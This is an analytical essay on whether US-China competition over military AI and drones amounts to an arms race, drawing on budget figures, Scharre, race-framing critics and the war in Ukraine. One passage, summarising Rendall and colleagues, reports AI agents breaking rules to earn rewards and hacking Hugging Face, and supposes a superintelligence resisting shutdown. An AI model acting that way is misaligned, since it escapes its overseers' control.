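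The senators who write the annual defence bill moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into it, but only a little of this was for drones. MeriTalk reports $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. That $6.2 billion is less than an eighth of the Drone Dominance request. If all of it comes on top of the $21.0 billion that the Pentagon put in its regular budget for both kinds of system, the total is $27.2 billion, 65 percent more than the $16.5 billion sought in 2026. If it is already part of the regular request, the rise is 27 percent.

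Growth in the total defence budget is also closer to Wallace's threshold than the failure of one bill would suggest. The budget grew by 17 percent in fiscal 2026, from $861.9 billion to $1,009.1 billion, mainly because of the previous reconciliation bill. If Congress passes only the regular $1,100 billion, growth will average 13 percent a year over the two years. Inflation takes a few points off that, and so does the difference between permission to spend, which these figures measure, and money actually spent, which Wallace measured. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for having committed only half of the earlier reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. On balance, American spending is growing faster than normal, but its growth may or may not exceed 10 percent a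 year.

### The Chinese side

An arms race needs two countries. The Chinese government announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defence budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Prices in China hardly rose over those years, so real growth was about the same. That rate is between the 4 to 5 percent that Wallace treated as normal and the 10 percent that marks an arms race.

Foreign analysts generally think that China spends more on its military than it announces, but if the unreported share stays constant, total spending still grows at the announced rate. The bigger problem is that a secret AI programme could grow very fast within a total that grows by 7 percent. Beijing publishes no figure for military AI, and the procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues studied show no yearly trend.

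Wallace's score multiplies the two countries' growth rates in military spending, so one country's spending spree could register as an arms race between two, a fault critics found long ago. If China's spending keeps growing at 7 percent and Congress grants the full American request, a 44 percent increase, the score is 308, whereas two countries that each grow by 10 percent score only 100. With just the regular budget, a 9 percent increase, the score is 63. Wallace's smoothing would shrink the effect of a one-year jump but wouldn't remove the problem. His written definition is the better guide, and China does not meet it on the published numbers.

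### China, Ukraine or Iran

For an arms race, Wallace also required that the rivalry cause the growth. The Department of War attributes Drone Dominance to "lessons learned from recent conflicts". When DefenseScoop asked about the drone money, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine, where drones now fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers, and designs change within weeks. Rogers said that any surviving reconciliation bill would have to deal with the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had caused in the defence budget. Part of the missile money replaces interceptors that American forces fired in the past year.

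Some of the growth has domestic causes and is not a response to a foreign army. The $350 billion includes almost $30 billion for run-down barracks and other facilities, and $870 million for school vouchers for soldiers' children. The department also promises hundreds of thousands of jobs in its slides.

China is still part of the explanation. DAWG replaced Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. Deterring China is one of the four aims of the department's current strategy, although the budget lines that name the Pacific or Taiwan total $13.7 billion, under 1 percent of the request. That total excludes submarines and bombers, which would matter most in a war with China. Drone Dominance also has $13.5 billion for moving and supplying drones under attack, which seems more useful in the western Pacific than in a land war.

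Ukraine and Iran probably explain the timing and the kind of weapon, while China probably explains part of the scale. The Senate committee lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together as the threat, then discusses weaknesses that American operations in 2026 exposed, such as thin stocks of munitions. Wallace distinguishes rivalry from domestic causes, and lessons from other countries' wars fit neither category. But if the Pentagon would have bought most of these drones after watching Ukraine, whatever China did, then this part of the build-up isn't mainly a race with Beijing.

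### Why the label might fit after all

The debate over whether to call AI competition an arms race predates the 2027 request. *Mainframes*, CSET's study of the language people use about AI, lists an early 2020 article by Crispin Rovere whose title calls the AI race an arms race. The 2027 request gives people who hold that view a much stronger case than they had then.

The drone request alone would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets, ahead of Ukraine's, South Korea's and Israel's, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests that DAWG's increase may be the largest one-year increase any defence office has had. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, called it the "largest single commitment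 to autonomous warfare in history".

Scharre's original argument also no longer fits the spending figures. In 2020, AI spending was too small to move the defence budget. The department now wants $102.5 billion through reconciliation for drones, computing and related projects, which equals 10 percent of the entire 2026 budget. AI and autonomy alone could bring total budget growth to about Wallace's threshold, which was far from true when Scharre wrote.

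Supporters of the "arms race" label can add that Chinese planners won't wait for the Senate to act. They have to prepare for what Washington says it intends to build, and Hegseth has talked about millions of attack drones in the years to come. If they respond in kind, their spending figures will show it only later, and some of the spending may never appear in them. The race will then have been going on for years by the time the figures meet Wallace's test.

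This objection is serious, because any test based on past spending will detect a race late, but it describes a race that might start. Congress seems unwilling to grant the full request, and officials call it a one-time increase, whereas an arms race needs continued growth. Congress could also leave the total unchanged and let the Pentagon move money within it. Emil Michael said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department might give up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). That would be ordinary modernisation under Wallace's definition. The answer would change if the Chinese budget grew by 10 percent or more a year for several years while the American one kept climbing.

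### A competition in adoption

In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre offered an alternative to "arms race". He called the contest an "adoption competition", in which each military tries to make effective use of a technology that both can get.

Scharre's argument compares the American companies' lead with the US military's delay in adopting their models. He supposed that the best American AI companies are six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones. He put the US military five years behind the companies, which he thought was charitable, and said ten might be nearer. An army that takes five years to use a new model gains almost nothing from a supplier who is one year ahead. Cutting that delay to three years would save two years, at least twice the supposed lead. His numbers are rough guesses, and the Pentagon has sped up since, at least for office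 work. The reasoning holds as long as the military's delay is much longer than the gap between the companies.

Scharre adds that being first matters less than working out how to use an invention. Armies had to decide what a tank was for, and cavalry officers were reluctant to find out. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies have helped the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented them or dominated the newest industry. He therefore pays most attention to engineers, training and ordinary firms.

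The Pentagon's Replicator drone programme is an example of failed adoption. The Pentagon bought drones that were ready to build, but according to Defense One they had persistent technical faults and connected badly with existing command systems. They also cost too much and took too long to make in the numbers required. The programme had no software that could direct large groups of different drones, and no dedicated budget line. More advanced AI models would have fixed few of these problems.

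The department seems to have learned something from this. Of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, $16.9 billion is for buying drones. Another $22.4 billion is for logistics, software that lets drones work together, training and exercises. That is roughly the split you would expect if the department thought adoption was the hard part. But Defense One points out that DAWG lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit $54.6 billion in a year.

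The adoption view leaves open which country is ahead and how fast to go. Scharre told Rodriguez that it isn't clear who has the advantage. A guest in another interview published by 80,000 Hours worries that Pentagon bureaucracy prevents rapid adoption and that the People's Liberation Army may be better placed to bring AI into its forces. Hegseth already measures success partly by the speed of adoption, so he could accept Scharre's description and keep every deadline in his memo. The practical difference is that someone who believes in a race for the best model will check whether soldiers have the newest one within 30 days, while Scharre would check whether a unit fights better with it.

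### An arms race in speed

Scharre does think one kind of arms race over AI is possible, in which armies compete to make decisions faster, though it has little to do with money. He takes the idea from biology, where predators and prey evolve to run faster in response to each other, and both end up using more energy with neither better off.

Suppose country A's air-defence crews take ten seconds to approve each shot. Country B fields drones that arrive in groups too large for the crews to handle, so A lets its software fire without approval. B's operators now lose drones before they can react, so B lets the drones choose their own targets. A responds by giving the software control of whole batteries along the border. Neither side has gained an advantage, and far fewer people are deciding what to shoot at. This is the security dilemma again, except that the two sides compete on reaction time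 rather than weapons. Several of these steps are software changes that cost very little, so Wallace's test would not detect them.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. Political leaders might then be unable to stop a war, because their own forces would act faster than the leaders could give orders.

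Something similar has already happened in stock markets, where trading firms automated to beat one another by milliseconds. This has led to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly collapse or leap. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too far. Scharre points out that armies have no regulator who can impose a halt on all of them.

How likely this is depends on how far the advantage of speed extends beyond missile defence. Warships have had automatic modes for missile defence since the 1980s, but even in that role, American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Scharre himself thinks that people and machines together currently make better decisions than machines alone, so an army that removes people from its decisions gives up quality for speed. If automated forces lose battles because they make poor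 decisions, their rivals will have no reason to copy them.

The spiral hasn't yet appeared in the war in Ukraine. When Scharre spoke to Rodriguez, people still controlled most of the tens of thousands of drones there remotely, and the drones mostly did not cooperate with one another. He expected this to take decades to change. The Pentagon is now trying to buy software that would let drones cooperate, and Defense One doubts that a person could supervise thousands of such systems at once. So the race in speed could begin with a purchase officials justify on other grounds, such as letting one operator command more drones.

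## The case for abandoning the race framing

Scharre wants a better name for the contest with China. Other critics think that calling it a race does harm even if China is as much of a rival as Hegseth says. The argument goes back at least to 2018, when Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and the story of one carry risks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their point and added that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

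The American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the contest has no finish line, and that calling it a race makes each country look hostile to the other and rewards speed over caution. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but argue that governments weigh costs against benefits when they regulate medicines, cars and toxic chemicals, and that officials who believe in a race stop doing this for AI. Other critics add that the race framing suits companies that want light regulation.

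### A contest with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing that ended the space race. Rivals copy each other's weapons, so a country that wanted to win for good would have to either conquer its rival, or destroy its rival's research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They suspect American officials haven't thought that far ahead, and want them to be open about it if they have.

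Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge that has published a series of essays against the arms-race framing. She writes that because nobody knows where the finish line is, the race's only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Harding and the White House both recommend the space race as a model, but for opposite reasons. Hers is that the rivals ended up using diplomacy to agree on rules.

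An official can justify waiving a test for six months to reach a finish line, but if the race has no finish line, the same reasoning will justify waiving the test next year and the year after. Hegseth's memo has this problem, because he tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war and also expects the race to last for the foreseeable future. Officials can answer that "race" is a figure of speech and that the nuclear arms race had no finish line either, but that supports using the word more than it supports the policy.

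The objection is weaker against people who expect superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human at most intellectual tasks. They think the race has a finish line, because the first country to build such a system might be able to stop everyone else from building one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, mainly because knowledge about AI spreads quickly.

### Safety rules as handicaps

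In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats the ban as the high point of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that outpacing a rival does more for national security than overseeing AI companies.

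Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, doesn't dispute that there is a race, but he argues that giving up regulation wouldn't make a country safer. It would do so only if the country's lead lasted, rules slowed companies down a lot, and a country that was ahead without rules was safer than one that kept them. He rejects all three assumptions.

His case against the last assumption is the most convincing. If an American model can guide a small group through making a biological weapon, Americans are in danger whichever country is ahead. Checking models before release and screening orders for synthetic DNA might reduce that danger.

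He has less evidence that rules don't slow companies down. He writes that companies find clear rules easier to work with than uncertain liability, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. An AI company whose rival is a few months behind may care about a delay that a steelmaker would hardly notice. Martha Lane Fox, another of the Cambridge essayists, points to aviation, where companies innovate under strict testing, but she notes that this safety culture took decades to develop, which is longer than people who believe in a race think they have.

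The race argument has so far been less persuasive to voters than to officials. Americans do want to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. But when pollsters made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result, though a coalition of artists campaigning for limits on AI commissioned that poll. Many Americans seem to want both US leadership and stricter rules, which is close to what Arbel and Tokson recommend.

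People may also be more open to international limits than the race framing implies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that respondents preferred international rules to national ones, and more strongly for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace.

### Who benefits from the word

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used China to argue against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, when California considered a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that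 it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later decided that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

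The Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so it isn't a neutral account, but it includes evidence that complicates the charge. Under President Biden, the race framing led to export controls on advanced chips, which Nvidia called misguided and Anthropic wanted tightened. The framing has therefore justified heavy government intervention as well as light regulation. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay in Palladium, fits this evidence better because it argues that companies use the language of great-power competition to invite regulation they like and prevent regulation they don't.

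Companies may also be more consistent in how they describe AI than their critics are. Stone, in *International AI Narratives Research*, compared 300,000 words about AI from Britain, the EU and the United States. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a journey that is also a race, while campaigners and academics never settled on one description. Stone presented these findings in a talk, so they deserve less weight than those in a reviewed paper.

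All of this is good evidence that companies find the word "race" useful. But the warning can be true even if companies profit from it, and some people who talk about a race with China sincerely fear losing it.

### Three dangers of racing to superintelligence

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers if the United States and China raced to superintelligence: a country's rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI.

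The first is an odd argument against racing, since a rival can also overtake a country that doesn't race. It works only if the rival would otherwise have stayed out, and Rendall and colleagues think China might have. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also think American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they say China may feel forced to join a race if the Americans keep announcing one.

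War between the United States and China could start in several ways. AI capability can't be counted the way missiles can, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Either might attack first if it thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which they could already fight over, makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless.

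Their greatest worry is loss of control. A superintelligent system might pursue goals that its makers never intended and resist being switched off. In a race, the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, because one uncontrolled system could be enough. Rendall and colleagues say that current systems already break rules knowingly to earn training rewards, and cite the investigations into OpenAI's agents, which hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. This is evidence that today's methods of control fail, but much weaker evidence of how a superintelligent system would behave.

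Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner, who wanted a large American lead so that Washington could use part of it to slow down and make AI safe. He assumes that China would not start a war to prevent this and that an American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator at home.

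The proposed alternative to the race framing is compatible with rivalry. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share whatever makes such systems safer. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Much of this has little to do with what the Pentagon is buying. Neither software that recognises a submarine from its sonar signature nor most of the drones in the 2027 budget will escape human control in the way Rendall and colleagues fear. Their argument applies to the Pentagon mainly when officials cite military competition to hurry the companies that build frontier models.

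### Can talk of a race start one?

The critics' boldest claim is that the race framing creates the security dilemma it describes. Arbel and Tokson call it a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. On this account, American leaders who announce a race and spend on it look aggressive to Beijing, and whatever China spends in response then seems to confirm that there is a race.

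Testing this first requires knowing how common race talk is. *Mainframes*, the 2020 CSET study mentioned earlier, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for any description of AI as a competition, from "arms race" and "Sputnik moment" to "battle for talent". The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the idea to explain events, though a growing share used it to call for change or criticised it. In the United States, those who used it to call for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

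*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a much larger follow-up, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It counted 1,702 descriptions of AI as a competition, compared with 480 about killer robots, 688 about mass unemployment and 670 about an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common of the four ideas, but it appeared in only 1.3 percent of the AI articles from 2020. The largest source was PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases and accounted for 380 of the 1,702. The search also counted words like "battle" and "competition" close to "AI", so it picked up companies competing for customers as well as countries preparing for war.

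Both studies are dated because they end years before the AI Action Plan. Counting words also can't show what effect the words had, so survey experiments are more useful. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told every American respondent that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a quotation from a senior National Security Council official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead, and their views hardly changed. Others read Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, which reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent.

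That suggests a warning can undo some of the appeal of racing. But a similar warning about war, paired with a Stephen Hawking quotation about using AI for the good of all people, had little effect on a third group, so the result for Musk's message may be fragile. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that race talk makes cooperation unthinkable. Respondents who wanted more military AI were about as likely as others to want cooperation with China (the correlation between the two answers was -0.05).

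Other research suggests that Americans' views on AI weapons depend partly on whether they hear that foreign countries are building them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, found that Americans' moral objections to autonomous weapons faded when they heard that adversaries already had them, according to a report on his lecture in The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In a Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when the question mentioned another country working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal AI weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were developing them. If news about allies also raises support, fear of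 an enemy can't fully explain the increase.

These results support one part of the argument, that the public is more willing to accept a build-up at home when it believes other countries are building up. But the experiments test the effect of news about other countries' weapons, not the effect of calling the situation a race. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives two groups the same facts and calls the situation a race for only one of them. These experiments also don't test the officials who make the decisions.

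There is even less evidence from the Chinese side. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the kind of effect the critics predict, but it is a single remark. Chinese planners can also see American chip controls and defence budgets, so even if China did speed up its AI development, it would be hard to tell whether the race language had contributed.

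### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Twice in the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that they were behind the Soviet Union in a vital weapon, and spent more because of it. The first scare was about bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviets seem to have flown the same few aircraft overhead more than once, and American intelligence then predicted a fleet of hundreds. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. Photographs from U-2 spy planes soon showed that the Soviet fleet was small.

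The missile gap followed in the late 1950s, when leading American experts thought the Soviets were ahead in intercontinental missiles and might be able to launch a successful first strike. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Daniel Ellsberg, one of those experts, later revealed that a 1961 intelligence estimate had counted four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. Army and Navy analysts had doubted the gap, but the people pressing for more missiles sidelined them.

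The correction did not stop the build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, although its leaders knew by then that they were ahead. The Soviets also built rapidly and had overtaken the Americans in land-based missiles by about 1970. Historians disagree about how much the Soviets were responding to the American build-up, since the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet domestic politics also mattered. Still, this is probably the closest thing on record to a false belief in a race helping to cause one.

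These cases support the critics on one point, which is that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive spending, especially when the people promoting it want the weapons. But the mistake was about the number of bombers and missiles, and better intelligence, rather than a ban on the word "gap", would have corrected it. The Bulletin article also discusses the American atomic bomb project, which scientists urged on the government because they feared a German bomb. Hitler had decided against a crash programme in 1942, but the scientists could not have known that, and the article concludes that they were right to press ahead. Even so, the project created secrets that Soviet spies stole.

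Such mistakes may be harder to correct with AI, because photographs cannot show how good a targeting model is. The engineer Missy Cummings has warned that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible.

### Would China build it anyway?

Defenders of the race framing can reply that China would build military AI whatever Americans called the competition, because the People's Liberation Army has submarines to find and a possible war over Taiwan to plan for. The order of events also suggests that American talk didn't start the race. Transformer dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI, so by that account Chinese ambition came first. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that officials are right to worry about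 China's military and economic advantage, though his paper is mainly about the moral side of the contest (Drexel (2026), *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*).

Defenders of the framing can add that dropping the word "race" would not change anyone's incentives. American companies compete hard with one another, and would do so even if no politician ever mentioned China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic of the race narrative who makes much the same point, that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. He takes this as a reason to doubt the story about China, but defenders can argue from the same fact that the competition would continue without that story.

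The two sides are partly talking about different races. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a "dangerous fiction" that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world, and decent evidence supports him. According to Transformer, China's main national strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt to build superintelligence would require. But the army's procurement notices are about torpedoes, satellites and command software, and they show that it wants these soon. China can be in a hurry to build better targeting software without trying to reach superintelligence first.

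The evidence is therefore enough to reject the claim that China is known to be racing to superintelligence, but it gives little reason to think that the PLA would slow down if American officials stopped talking about a race. Nobody can observe what China would have done if Washington had never used the term. The pace of China's programme may still depend partly on what the Americans build, and the procurement notices don't show whether it does.

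The framing's effects at home are easier to see. Companies and officials have repeatedly used it to oppose particular safety rules, and Hegseth used it to rank the risk of delay above the risk of error. Deleting the word "race" from his memo would achieve nothing if the deadlines and waivers stayed. Requiring each project to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake would meet much of Arbel and Tokson's complaint, even if the memo kept the word.

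## The case that a two-power picture leaves out too much

Hegseth, Scharre and the critics of the word "race" disagree about how to describe the contest between the United States and China, but they all focus on those two countries. Another group of critics thinks this focus is a mistake, because much of today's military AI comes out of smaller wars, especially the one in Ukraine.

Russia is the best example for critics of the two-power picture. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russia isn't trying to compete in frontier models and that its developers adapt open Western and Chinese ones instead. Yet Russia has probably fielded an attack drone, the V2U, that picks its own targets. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run the targeting software, but none of the radio parts an operator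 would need to control the drone. An official who ranked countries by their best AI models would not have expected such a drone from Russia.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make this argument most fully in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They group together civil wars, proxy wars (in which outside powers arm local fighters), wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They argue that researchers on AI and war have paid these conflicts much less attention because those researchers see war between great powers as the main risk of catastrophe. Smaller wars, they say, speed up the development of military AI, which then spreads to other states and armed groups. This could heighten great-power rivalry, make terrorism deadlier, and make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI.

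### Drones that finish the flight themselves

The evidence is strongest for the first link. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with a drone just before it reaches its target. Engineers responded with software that flies the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one such Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis, which dozens of units already use. The pilot steers it towards the enemy, selects a target on a screen and lets go of the control stick. A small onboard computer then keeps the drone on course for up to the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on combat footage.

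This software is cheap and seems to work very well. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that AI guidance raises hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine, and the module costs $50 to $100. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted ten times as many AI-guided strikes in 2026 as before, though these could still be a small share of all drone strikes.

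Kempkey and colleagues judge it "close to certain" that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They add that Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone video, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

### How Merops spread

Merops is a small drone that chases and destroys other drones. Eric Schmidt, former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, founded the company behind it in 2023. He meant to build attack drones, but his Ukrainian hosts persuaded him that interceptors were a better investment, according to Military Times' *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (2026). Merops fits in the back of a pickup truck, uses AI to identify and track its target, and keeps working when the enemy jams satellite signals, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA trimit în Orientul Mijlociu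 un sistem anti-dronă care și-a dovedit eficiența*.

Ukrainian forces first used the Merops interceptor drone in June 2024 against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Merops has since brought down more than 1,000 of them in Ukraine. Poland and Romania received it in November 2025, after Russian drones had repeatedly entered NATO airspace. When Iran launched Shaheds at American positions in early 2026, the US Army bought 13,000 of the interceptors in eight days. Lithuania bought 48 in April. By October Merops had become a "program of record", an established Army programme, in only 142 days, according to *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026).

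It is less clear how autonomous Merops is. *Румъния тества американски дронове-прехващачи, управлявани от изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report in 24 Chasa that draws on Reuters, says the interceptor follows and destroys its target without constant human control. Military Times mentions soldiers flying it with an Xbox controller. Both could be true at different stages of a flight.

An AI weapon moved from the war in Ukraine to the US Army in under two years, and rivalry with China had little to do with it. Ukraine asked the Pentagon in August 2025 for help making more interceptors, and Washington declined. The Army placed its large order only after American forces had used up hundreds of Patriot missiles, at more than $3 million each, on Iranian drones. This sequence weakens the reply a defender of the race framing could make, that Washington must have been watching because it bought the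 weapon.

### From a small war to a large one

Weapons also spread among America's rivals. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a community that trades battlefield lessons, parts and labour. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. These exchanges are good evidence that drones are spreading, but not that AI is spreading with them.

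Bondar's figures for AI hardware look very different. She counted 705 processors, memory units and sensors that could support AI and came from Russian drones. American companies had made more than half of them, and Chinese companies less than 9 percent. Her figures and the earlier ones measure different things, so both may be right. But hers suggest that the computing in Russia's autonomous drones depends largely on ordinary American electronics that reach Russia despite sanctions. Chip controls aimed at keeping the most advanced processors from China would do little to stop that supply.

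Armed groups have so far gained human skills from these wars, but Kempkey and colleagues found no case of them gaining AI. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before the reported infiltration, so Ukraine can't be the cause. Kempkey and colleagues still think smaller wars will likely make terrorist attacks more successful, because fighters learn skills there that no manual teaches. That is plausible, though any gain in AI remains a forecast.

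They also multiply four numbers to describe how a small war might draw in great powers: how often wars that could do so break out, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often that leads to a dangerous confrontation, and how often diplomats fail to calm it. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten such wars break out in a decade, great powers back opposite sides in three, one in ten of those becomes dangerous, and diplomats fail one time in twenty. The chance of a great-power war in that decade would be about 1.5 percent. If AI shortened the time for talks and diplomats failed twice as often, the chance would be about 3 percent.

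The obvious objection is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, and none of them led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was real and that leaders managed it because they had hours to decide and had learned over many crises how to talk to each other. AI might remove some of that time. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has yet seen this happen, and AI might also improve early warning.

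The paper acknowledges that the later links in its argument are weak. It calls the question of whether faster development of military AI raises the risk of great-power war "genuinely open". The risk could even fall if cheap drones favour the defender, as they arguably have in Ukraine. The step to losing control of AI is the most speculative, since it requires smaller states or armed groups to obtain systems far more capable than a drone's guidance module. The paper's ratings also cover only whether a risk goes up, not by how much. It never estimates the risk of great-power war, so it can't establish whether smaller wars come within a factor of ten of that risk, which is the comparison that prompted the paper. It claims only that researchers should stop assuming the gap is large.

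### Countries outside the race

In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that the arms-race metaphor harms "middle powers", meaning every rich or middle-income country except the United States and China, because it makes their AI policy look like a choice of which side to join. She thinks they should ask which parts of the supply chain they depend on and where they have strengths of their own. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so no country can make everything at home. She cites Vietnam, which supports a domestic AI company and research on local-language models while keeping foreign partnerships.

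New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) had made a related complaint from within the US, arguing that talk of an arms race leads American officials to neglect the civilian uses of AI, while China's plan for the technology covers schools, pensions and courts.

Coyle writes about economies, but governments in eastern Europe face the same questions in defence. Romania shares a 650-kilometre land border with Ukraine, and Russian drones have crossed it many times. After one incident near Galați, the authorities evacuated more than 200 people. Romania needs to know which interceptors it can get soon, and whether it can make them itself. It has a joint plan with Ukraine to produce drones.

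Price matters a great deal for interceptors. Merops costs about $15,000 per interceptor, while typical Ukrainian ones cost $1,000 to $3,000. Stanislav Gryshyn, whose company makes one of the cheaper kind, told Military Times that a country facing 60 Shaheds at once needs interceptors that cost $2,000. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the price difference supports his point. Allies are also starting to look to Ukraine for AI. A Ukrainian company's targeting module came third among more than 60 entries in a NATO contest (Mukhina, 2026).

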